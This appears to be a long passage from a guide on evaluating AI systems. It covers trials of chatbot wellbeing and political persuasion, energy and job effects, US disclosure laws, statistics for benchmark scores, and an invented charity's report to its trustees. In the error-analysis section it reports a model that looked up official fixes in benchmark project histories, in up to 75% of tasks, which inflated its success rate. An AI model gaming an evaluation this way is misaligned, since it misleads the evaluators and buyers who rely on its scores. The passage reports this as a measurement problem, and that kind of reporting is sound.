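Studying effects on people takes volunteers, meters or employment records. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also assigned each person to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice, which made nine groups.

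For the same amount of use, people in both voice groups ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. The effects on dependence were small, with coefficients of −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging one on a scale from 1 to 5. Adjusting for use may also remove part of the effect that the trial was meant to measure, because the voice affected how long people talked. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for people with text.

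People who talked for longer were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. This is the trial's most worrying result, but it has the weakest evidence because participants chose how long to talk. Someone who was already having a bad month might have talked to the chatbot more for that reason.

The trial can show how different settings of GPT-4o affect people, but not whether ChatGPT is better or worse for them than no chatbot, because everyone in the trial used one. Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain that. Researchers would need a group without a chatbot to measure the effect of GPT-4o itself. They would also need a group that used a rival chatbot to compare it with GPT-4o.

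*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) uses a more precise design. The researchers adjusted the model internally to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user, and randomly assigned people to different strengths over 20 daily sessions. Because only this trait varies, a developer could use the design to find out how much warmth is too much.

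Neither experiment lasted long enough to show what happens after a year. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, through less contact with people. But 63% of the sample had dropped out, and the researchers had not assigned the rest to use the service. They corrected statistically for the dropouts, which helps only if their assumptions about who left are right. The survey justifies running a longer trial, but its evidence is too weak to blame a particular model.

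### Political persuasion

Persuasion is easier to attribute to a model. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in the UK each talk to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The effect is the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

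| Model | Shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.51 |
| Grok-3 | 9.05 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.62 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size and differ in their later training, yet the gap in persuasiveness between them is larger than the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. A persuasion score for one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next.

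The measured effect also depends on the model's instructions. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for those told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, which is a good reason to measure both. All these figures are for models instructed to persuade, so they aren't estimates of how far a chatbot sways people who ask it an ordinary question about politics.

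A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people. In 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, the AI systems beat members of the public by 8.2 points and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. Further coaching didn't close the gap, but limiting the AI to human message length and speed did, which suggests that its advantage lies in producing more information faster. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real money for Save the Children.

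The donations are evidence that these conversations can change what people do, not just the opinions they report to researchers. They don't show how AI would affect an election. Suppose that 2% of voters have such a conversation with a party's chatbot and each moves by 12 points. Average opinion then moves by 0.24 points. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month, which would leave about 0.1 points. That could decide a very close vote, but the other party can use a chatbot too. A trial can measure how far a conversation moves each voter, but not how many voters would have one or how the other party would respond.

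### Energy

In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) used Google's own meters to find that the median text prompt in the Gemini app took 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), less energy than watching nine seconds of television. The figure covers the AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory beside them, idle machines kept ready for surges in demand, and cooling and other overheads. It leaves out training, external networks and the user's own device.

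Energy estimates depend heavily on what they include. Google's estimate for the same prompt would be 0.10 Wh under a narrower definition that other researchers had used. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh but didn't explain what that included, so nobody can tell which company's product uses less. Google's figure also covers an app rather than a single model, because several models work on each prompt. It goes out of date quickly, since Google cut the energy for a median prompt 33-fold in a year.

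Multiplying the median energy per prompt by the number of prompts gives the wrong total. If 90 prompts use 0.24 Wh each and ten long ones use 3.24 Wh each, the median is 0.24 Wh, and multiplying it by 100 gives 24 Wh. The real total is 54 Wh, and the ten long prompts account for 60% of it. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, estimate that the most demanding 10% of requests at Australian universities use about 60% of the electricity. One visible prompt can also set off several hidden calls to a model. They conclude that the usual calculation misses 70% of the electricity now and could miss 93% by 2030.

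Those results come from a simulation with uncertain inputs. For a university with 20,000 students, the estimate for 2026 is 17.3 megawatt-hours a year, with a range from 3.1 to 47.1. But the argument against using a median is arithmetic, so it would hold even if every number in the simulation were wrong.

Comparing the energy use of particular models requires measurements under the same conditions. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) measures open models such as Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1 on the same kinds of chip, with software that companies use in practice. It counts only the energy used by the chips, which account for 50% to 70% of a data centre's power. Outsiders can't take the same measurements for a model that its developer keeps on its own computers.

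None of this should affect the housing charity's decision. At 100 enquiries a week and 0.24 Wh each, a year of drafts would take about 1.2 kilowatt-hours (kWh). If the true figure were 15 times higher, it would still be under 20 kWh. Energy use matters much more to a university or a government planning its electricity supply.

### Jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025; revised August 2026) used payroll records for millions of American workers to compare employment in occupations more and less exposed to generative AI. Exposure was measured by how much of an occupation's work the technology could affect. The study found no widespread job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with other occupations. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Employers were mostly hiring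 fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

The 19% is the gap that opened between young people's employment in the most exposed occupations and in the others, not the share of jobs that disappeared. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary by the same economists, reports that between November 2022 and June 2026 employment of young people fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. If both groups had started at 100, they would have ended at 89 and 110, and 89 is 19% below 110. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found a relative shortfall in a national survey, although the number of young people in exposed jobs there had barely changed.

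Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these patterns descriptive. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or allow for interest rates and remote working, which makes AI a more plausible cause. But the gap shrinks when they allow for education, it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys, and some of the trends began before people widely used generative AI. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) adds that total payroll in an industry would look the same so far whether AI was spreading slowly or having no effect.

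Even if AI caused the whole gap, researchers couldn't use the data to attribute any of it to a particular model, because the exposure scores describe occupations and the comparison doesn't account for which model, if any, an employer bought. A government can use such figures to plan training for school-leavers, but they don't help anyone choose between Claude and Gemini or decide whether a developer should release its next model.

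### Testing before release or monitoring in use

People disagree about whether developers can test for social impact before release or whether it can only be monitored afterwards. Solaiman and colleagues make a modest case for early testing, saying that tests without a context give only narrow insights but can still reveal patterns that would be unacceptable in any use. The persuasion trials support a stronger case, because a developer could run one on an unreleased model in a few weeks. Before release, a developer can still fix the model, and researchers can still find people who haven't used it.

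The case for monitoring is that some effects don't exist until a model is in wide use. A trial on an unreleased model can't show how thousands of employers will change their hiring. A trial of a few weeks could also miss dependence on the model that takes a year to develop, and the findings of a year-long trial might be out of date before it finished.

But monitoring has a serious weakness, because there may be no good comparison group once everybody can use a model. More than three years after ChatGPT came out, economists with millions of payroll records still can't say how much of the gap for young workers is due to AI. Incident reports don't solve this problem, because they depend on somebody noticing an incident, and nobody files a report when a firm decides not to advertise a trainee post.

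The method for measuring an effect should depend on how the effect arises. Developers can test before release for effects that arise between one person and the model within a few weeks, such as persuasion, and they have little excuse not to. Effects that depend on how employers, political parties or whole professions respond can only be monitored, so it makes sense to collect good baseline figures before the model comes into use.

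A staged release can measure some of these effects. A developer could offer a new companion feature to a random half of the people who want it, then compare how often the two halves see their friends six months later. This would measure effects on users but miss effects on everyone else, including the trainee who never got an interview and may not use AI at all.

### What the new disclosure laws require

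California and New York have passed laws on what developers must disclose about their most powerful models. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The table draws on the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The two texts are nearly identical on the points in the table.

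| Information | Do the two laws require it? |
|---|---|
| Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Yes, in public, for models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Yes, in public, if the developer also has annual revenue above $500 million |
| Critical safety incidents | Yes, to a state office, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |
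| Energy use, or the pay and conditions of data workers | No |
| Results of bias tests | No |
| Effects on emotional reliance, political opinion or jobs | No |

Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition would not cover a chatbot that made ten million people slightly lonelier, or a gradual decline in hiring.

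California's legislature found that incident reporting makes it possible to monitor the effects of AI after deployment. That is true of the incidents the law covers, but the public will see few details. The reports are exempt from public records laws. California will publish only anonymised annual totals from 2027, and New York will do the same from 2028. Developers may also redact trade secrets from the documents they publish.

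Legislators can reasonably start with disasters, and the laws don't stop anyone from publishing more. But the laws leave the gaps that Reuel and colleagues found almost unchanged, and they may draw evaluators towards catastrophic risk if developers do run the tests regulators demand. The EU's AI Act covers a little more. Solaiman and colleagues note that it requires labels on AI-generated content and bans some kinds of manipulation.

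Buyers can ask for figures that the law doesn't require. Garland and Heneghan want institutions to consider energy when they buy AI services, and providers to publish energy figures for each type of task. Unlike a single housing charity, a government department or a group of universities has bargaining power over a company the size of Google, and could refuse to sign a contract without figures for energy and moderators' pay. If developers mostly publish what helps them to sell, pressure from buyers might work faster than another law.

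## Analysing the results and reporting them

The housing charity now has a set of marked drafts, and the trustees want a recommendation. Somebody has to work out how much of each result could be luck and why the bad drafts went wrong, then write a report short enough for busy trustees to read.

### How far out a score could be

A model that answers 400 of 500 questions correctly scores 80%, but it would probably score a little more or less on another 500 questions of the same kind. The standard error estimates the typical size of this chance variation. For answers that are simply right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

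SE = √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. Here it comes to √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error, which is 3.5 points either way, so the interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5%.

That margin applies to the whole population of similar questions, not just the 500 in the test. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls performance on that population "generalized accuracy" and performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy". Intervals for benchmark accuracy are narrower because they leave out the uncertainty from sampling the questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The charity needs to know generalized accuracy because tenants will send new emails.

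The formula works badly for rare failures. If eight of the charity's 200 drafts are misleading, it gives an interval of 1.3% to 6.7%. The Wilson interval, a better method for small counts, gives 2.0% to 7.7%. If no drafts were misleading, the formula would wrongly give a margin of zero. A rough upper limit would then be 3/n, or 1.5% for 200 drafts.

The charity's rule allows ten misleading drafts, so eight is a pass, but the true rate could still be above 5%. Narrowing the margin of error to one percentage point would take about 1,500 drafts.

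#### Items that belong together

The formula also assumes that the items are independent. The charity's deadline test has 25 enquiries, each in four versions, and the model answers every version four times. Suppose it gives the right date in 388 of the 400 answers, or 97%. Treating these as 400 separate results gives a margin of 1.7 points. But the charity has only 25 independent results, so it should score each enquiry and calculate the standard error from those 25 scores. If all 12 mistakes came from three enquiries, with four mistakes each, the margin is 3.3 points, about twice as wide.

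The difference can be even greater on published benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller allowed for this grouping, the standard error of a model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

### Comparing two models

Suppose models A and B answer the same 500 questions.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 360 | 40 |
| **A wrong** | 20 | 80 |

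A scores 80% and B scores 76%. If the two scores came from different sets of questions, the margin on the 4-point difference would be 5.1 points, so A's lead could easily be luck. But both models answered the same questions, so, as in the charity's test of names, only the 60 on which they differed affect the comparison. The standard error of the paired difference is

√[((40 + 20)/500 − 0.04²) / 500] = 0.015.

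The margin of error is now 3.0 points, and A's lead is between 1 and 7 points. The paired method requires no extra testing, but it needs the result for every question, which is a good reason to publish those results.

Counting wins across benchmarks can be misleading. Miller illustrates this with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought wins two of three comparisons, by 3.1 points on a coding test and 2.7 on a multilingual maths test, while Galleon wins the third by 2.5 points on a set of harder maths problems. Only Galleon's lead is larger than its margin of error, because the coding test has only 164 questions and the multilingual test repeats 250 questions in several languages.

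The sample-size formula for user trials also has a paired version. For the same 80% chance of detecting a true difference d, a test needs about

n = 7.84 × v / d²,

where v is the variance of the item-by-item differences, about 0.12 in the example above. Detecting a 10-point difference takes about 90 questions, a 3-point difference about 1,000 and a 1-point difference about 9,300. With similar assumptions, Miller gets 969 questions for three points and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

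Asking each question several times also helps, but it reduces only the variation that comes from the model's own randomness. In one of Miller's examples, a test of 198 questions can detect a difference of 13.2 points if each model answers once and 7.5 points if each answers ten times. After that, only adding more questions would help much. Miller advises against lowering a model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random its output is, to make results look steadier. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour and can even increase the variation between questions.

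### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If a model has a 90% chance of success on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Its chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries is almost 100%. Researchers usually write these measures as pass^k (all k tries succeed) and pass@k (at least one of k tries succeeds), which are easy to confuse.

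Real results often don't fit this calculation, because an average of 90% can come about in very different ways.

| How the 90% comes about | At least once in eight | All eight |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | Almost 100% | 43% |
| Nine tasks in ten always succeed and the tenth never does | 90% | 90% |

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent completes a task on all k tries, to evaluate agents that deal with simulated customers. GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single try. If every task had been equally hard and every try independent, it would have completed only 2% of them on all eight tries. It completed about 25%, because some tasks were easy enough to complete nearly every time and others were nearly always too hard. A faulty answer key has a similar effect, because it causes a model to be marked wrong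 on the same item in every run.

The charity's deadline test shows the same pattern. At 97% accuracy per answer, the model would get all 16 answers right for about 61% of enquiries if its mistakes were independent. It did so for 22 of the 25, or 88%, because its mistakes were concentrated in the other three. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that this matters because people can do something about failures on an identifiable set of tasks, but not about failures that turn up in different places each time.

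Suppose a model succeeds in nine of ten runs of a task, and we want to estimate pass^8. Raising 0.9 to the eighth power gives 43%, but this method overestimates pass^k on average. For example, it gives a task that has succeeded in every run so far a 100% chance of succeeding in any number of future runs. Yao and colleagues instead calculate the share of possible sets of eight runs that contain only successes. There are 45 ways to choose eight runs from ten, and nine of them contain only successes, so the estimate is 9/45 = 20%.

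That method needs at least k runs of each task. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) use fewer runs by estimating how success rates are spread across the tasks. When they used five runs to predict measures of success over 60 runs, their average error was 1.4 points for 3,600 science questions, compared with 13.7 for the simple method. With sets of about 30 maths problems, the error was around five points, and the intervals in one such set were 25 to 30 points wide. They recommend counting directly if there are enough runs.

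### What the settings change

A model's score also depends on the prompt, the tools and the amount of computing. Many models now have an effort setting, which controls how much reasoning they do. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models at several effort levels. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 command-line tasks at "high" and 73 at "xhigh", the next level up. At "xhigh" it solved five tasks that it had failed at "high", but failed eight that it had solved.

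The eight-to-five split is weak evidence that extra effort made the model worse, because each task ran only once per setting and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance more than half the time. It also gives a buyer no reason to pay for the higher setting. On software tasks that the model solved at every level, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh. Turning reasoning off does not always save money, since one model then took about four times as many steps and cost 4.58 times as much as at low effort.

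How much extra computing improves scores depends heavily on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much higher token limits than usual. Raising the limit from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points on average on Humanity's Last Exam, but raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 on hard medical conversations from HealthBench. They recommend reporting a curve of scores at different amounts of computing instead of a single score.

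The gain also depended on whether the models got feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was 15.5 points when the researchers told the models whether each attempt was right and 8.3 points when they didn't. A tenant can't tell a model whether its legal advice is right, so the charity should ignore scores that depend on such feedback.

A model may not use all the reasoning tokens it is allowed, so a report should give the number it used. In *ReasonLab* (2026), models at a middle setting used only 7% to 20% of their reasoning budget. An eightfold increase in the budget added between 0.5 and 2.1 points.

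An agent's results also depend on its "scaffold", the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured how well benchmark rankings would hold up under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, scored 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the models alone scored 0.15 to 0.84, because some models suit some scaffolds better than others.

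Adding tasks doesn't solve this problem. With unlimited tasks, reliability would still be no higher than

V / (V + W/s),

where V is the variance between models, W is the variance due to how well particular models suit particular scaffolds, and s is the number of scaffolds. If V and W are equal, one scaffold gives at most 0.5 and four give at most 0.8. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of the existing benchmarks by no more than about 0.10. A buyer can avoid the problem by testing the complete system it intends to use.

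Giving every model the same prompt can be unfair, because the prompt may suit one model better than the others. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends keeping the scoring identical but letting the prompt vary if the aim is to measure the most each model can do. Evaluators should then record every change to the prompt and its effect. They should also tune the prompt on items that are separate from those used for the final score, or that score will be too high.

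The results should include cost, but the price of the model may be a small part of it. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that leading models cost two to three times as much per task as cheaper ones, but the difference was at most $0.37. If a better model costs the charity an extra 10p a draft and an adviser's time costs 30p a minute, the model pays for itself by saving the adviser 20 seconds per draft.

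### Finding out why a model failed

Error analysis starts with reading the failures and sorting them by likely cause. Suppose that five of the charity's eight misleading drafts answered emails that didn't give the date of the notice, and treated it as having arrived on the day the tenant wrote. To check whether the missing date explains these failures, the charity also needs to know how often the model answered such emails without misleading the tenant. If 30 of the 200 emails lacked the date, five of those 30 drafts were misleading (17%), compared with three of the other 170 (2%), which makes the explanation much more convincing.

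Next, the charity can add the missing dates to the five emails and run them again. If the new drafts are right, the missing date was probably the cause, and an instruction to ask for the date might help. The charity should test that instruction on new emails, because it wrote the instruction with these five in mind.

An evaluator can sometimes remove a cause without understanding it. In the charity's invented test of names, the model wrote misleading drafts more often under Nigerian names. The charity can delete tenants' names before the model sees their emails, even if it doesn't know why the names had this effect. This is only a partial remedy, because other clues to a tenant's background may remain.

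It is also worth reading some of the successes, because they can reveal problems that the failures don't. SWE-Bench Pro originally came with project histories that could contain the official fixes. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. After they removed the histories and restricted internet access, its success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

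The fault may also lie in the marking. Researchers at Princeton University found that some answer keys in τ-bench were wrong, so agents that were confident and right looked overconfident. Once the researchers removed the faulty tasks, nearly every agent's confidence predicted its success better.

### The charity's report

The charity can now write its report. The trustees chose the minimum standards before anyone read a draft. The model, dates and results in this example are invented.

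| Report to the trustees | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to let Model M draft email replies to tenants during 2027, with an adviser checking every draft |
| Recommendation | Start with English enquiries about deposits, and let the model draft replies to a random half of them. Keep Polish enquiries with our advisers. |
| Claim | On English enquiries like last year's, about 0.7% of replies would be misleading after the adviser's check (95% interval 0.3% to 1.8%). Our standard is 1%. |
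| System tested | Version of 2 November 2026, medium effort, no web search, tenants' names removed, 4p a draft |
| Main weakness | Drafts that assume the date of a notice. Advisers should check this first. |
| Not tested | Photographs of notices; clues to background other than names; whether tenants understand the replies and act on them; effects on trainees' jobs |
| When to stop | If a second adviser finds four misleading replies among the first 120 |
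| Expiry date | 31 March 2027, or sooner if the vendor changes the model, we change its instructions or the law changes |

| Dimension and test | Result | 95% interval | Minimum | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: correct deadlines (25 enquiries, 400 answers) | 97% | 94–100% | 95% | Yes |
| Knowledge: English drafts that don't mislead (200) | 96% | 92–98% | 95% | Yes |
| Users: planted errors that advisers caught (50) | 82% | 69–90% | 80% | Yes |
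| Truthfulness: drafts with no invented law (200) | 99% | 96–100% | 98% | Yes |
| Fairness: Polish drafts that don't mislead (100) | 90% | 83–94% | 95% | **No** |
| Safety: harmless but alarming requests answered (50) | 96% | 87–99% | 90% | Yes |

The 0.7% in the claim is the share of English drafts that were misleading (4%) multiplied by the share of errors that advisers missed (18%). Both figures are uncertain, so the interval around 0.7% is wide and extends above the 1% standard, which is why the report recommends a small start. A model that exactly met the standard would reach four misleading replies in the first 120 only about 3% of the time, so the stopping rule is unlikely to end the trial of an acceptable model by chance. However, the rule could easily miss a model that was slightly worse than the standard.

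The model met five of the minimums on the best estimate, but the interval around each of those estimates extends below the minimum. Requiring the whole interval to be above the minimum would have been safer, but the trustees would have needed thousands of drafts to pass even a good model. Relying on the best estimate is reasonable here because advisers check every draft and the first stage puts only deposits at risk, though it would be reckless for unchecked replies about evictions.

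### When an average is good enough

Suppose the trustees had instead required the six results to average at least 92%, the average of the six minimums. The model would have passed with an average of 93%, even though one Polish speaker in ten would have received a misleading draft. The 99% for truthfulness would have helped offset the Polish result in the average, but it doesn't help a Polish-speaking tenant who misses a deadline because of a misleading draft.

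Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) take the same view of safety in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They average an agent's consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score, but treat safety separately, as a hard limit. If safety were included in the average, an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look excellent.

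Their separate safety score still involves some averaging. It is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity, where a serious violation counts as 1 and a minor one as 0.25. An agent with one serious violation in 100 tasks and an agent with four minor ones both score 0.99. A company whose agent can delete a database should look at the chance of a violation and its severity separately.

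Averaging scores makes sense when a strength in one area makes up for a weakness in another. This is clearest for items of the same kind, since one sound draft about deposits is worth about as much as another. Averaging also makes sense for choosing between models that have already met every minimum, provided that the weights reflect the work the chosen model will do. An average has less random error than its parts, which is useful when each part has few items.

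Each minimum standard adds a chance of rejecting a good model. If each of six tests has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a good model, and the tests are independent, about one good model in four will fail at least one. The trustees should therefore set minimums only for failures they would not accept however good the other results were, and test enough items for each. The charity was right to collect 100 Polish enquiries, because a normal sample of 200 enquiries would include only about 20 in Polish, and two misleading drafts among those would not have shown whether the model met the minimum.

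### Signs of a weak report

The validity checklist from Bean and colleagues helps readers judge a benchmark. Other signs indicate a weak report on a good benchmark, and readers can spot most of them in a few minutes.

- It recommends a model without naming the decision, or makes a claim much broader than the test, such as "gives reliable legal advice" after a multiple-choice exam.
- It gives a score to two decimal places but no margin of error or number of items. On 200 items, the second decimal place means nothing.
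- It counts several versions of a question, or several runs, as if they were separate questions.
- It describes what a model "can do" without saying whether the model did it once or every time.
- It leaves out the model's version, effort setting, tools or cost, or the number of variants the developer tried.
- It drops refusals and unfinished answers without counting them.
- It has a pass mark that first appears alongside the results, often just below the score.
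- It contains no examples of failures. Even a very good model makes some mistakes, so either the test was too easy or nobody looked.
- Its list of what the evaluators didn't test is missing, or mentions only things that nobody would worry about.
- It has no expiry date.
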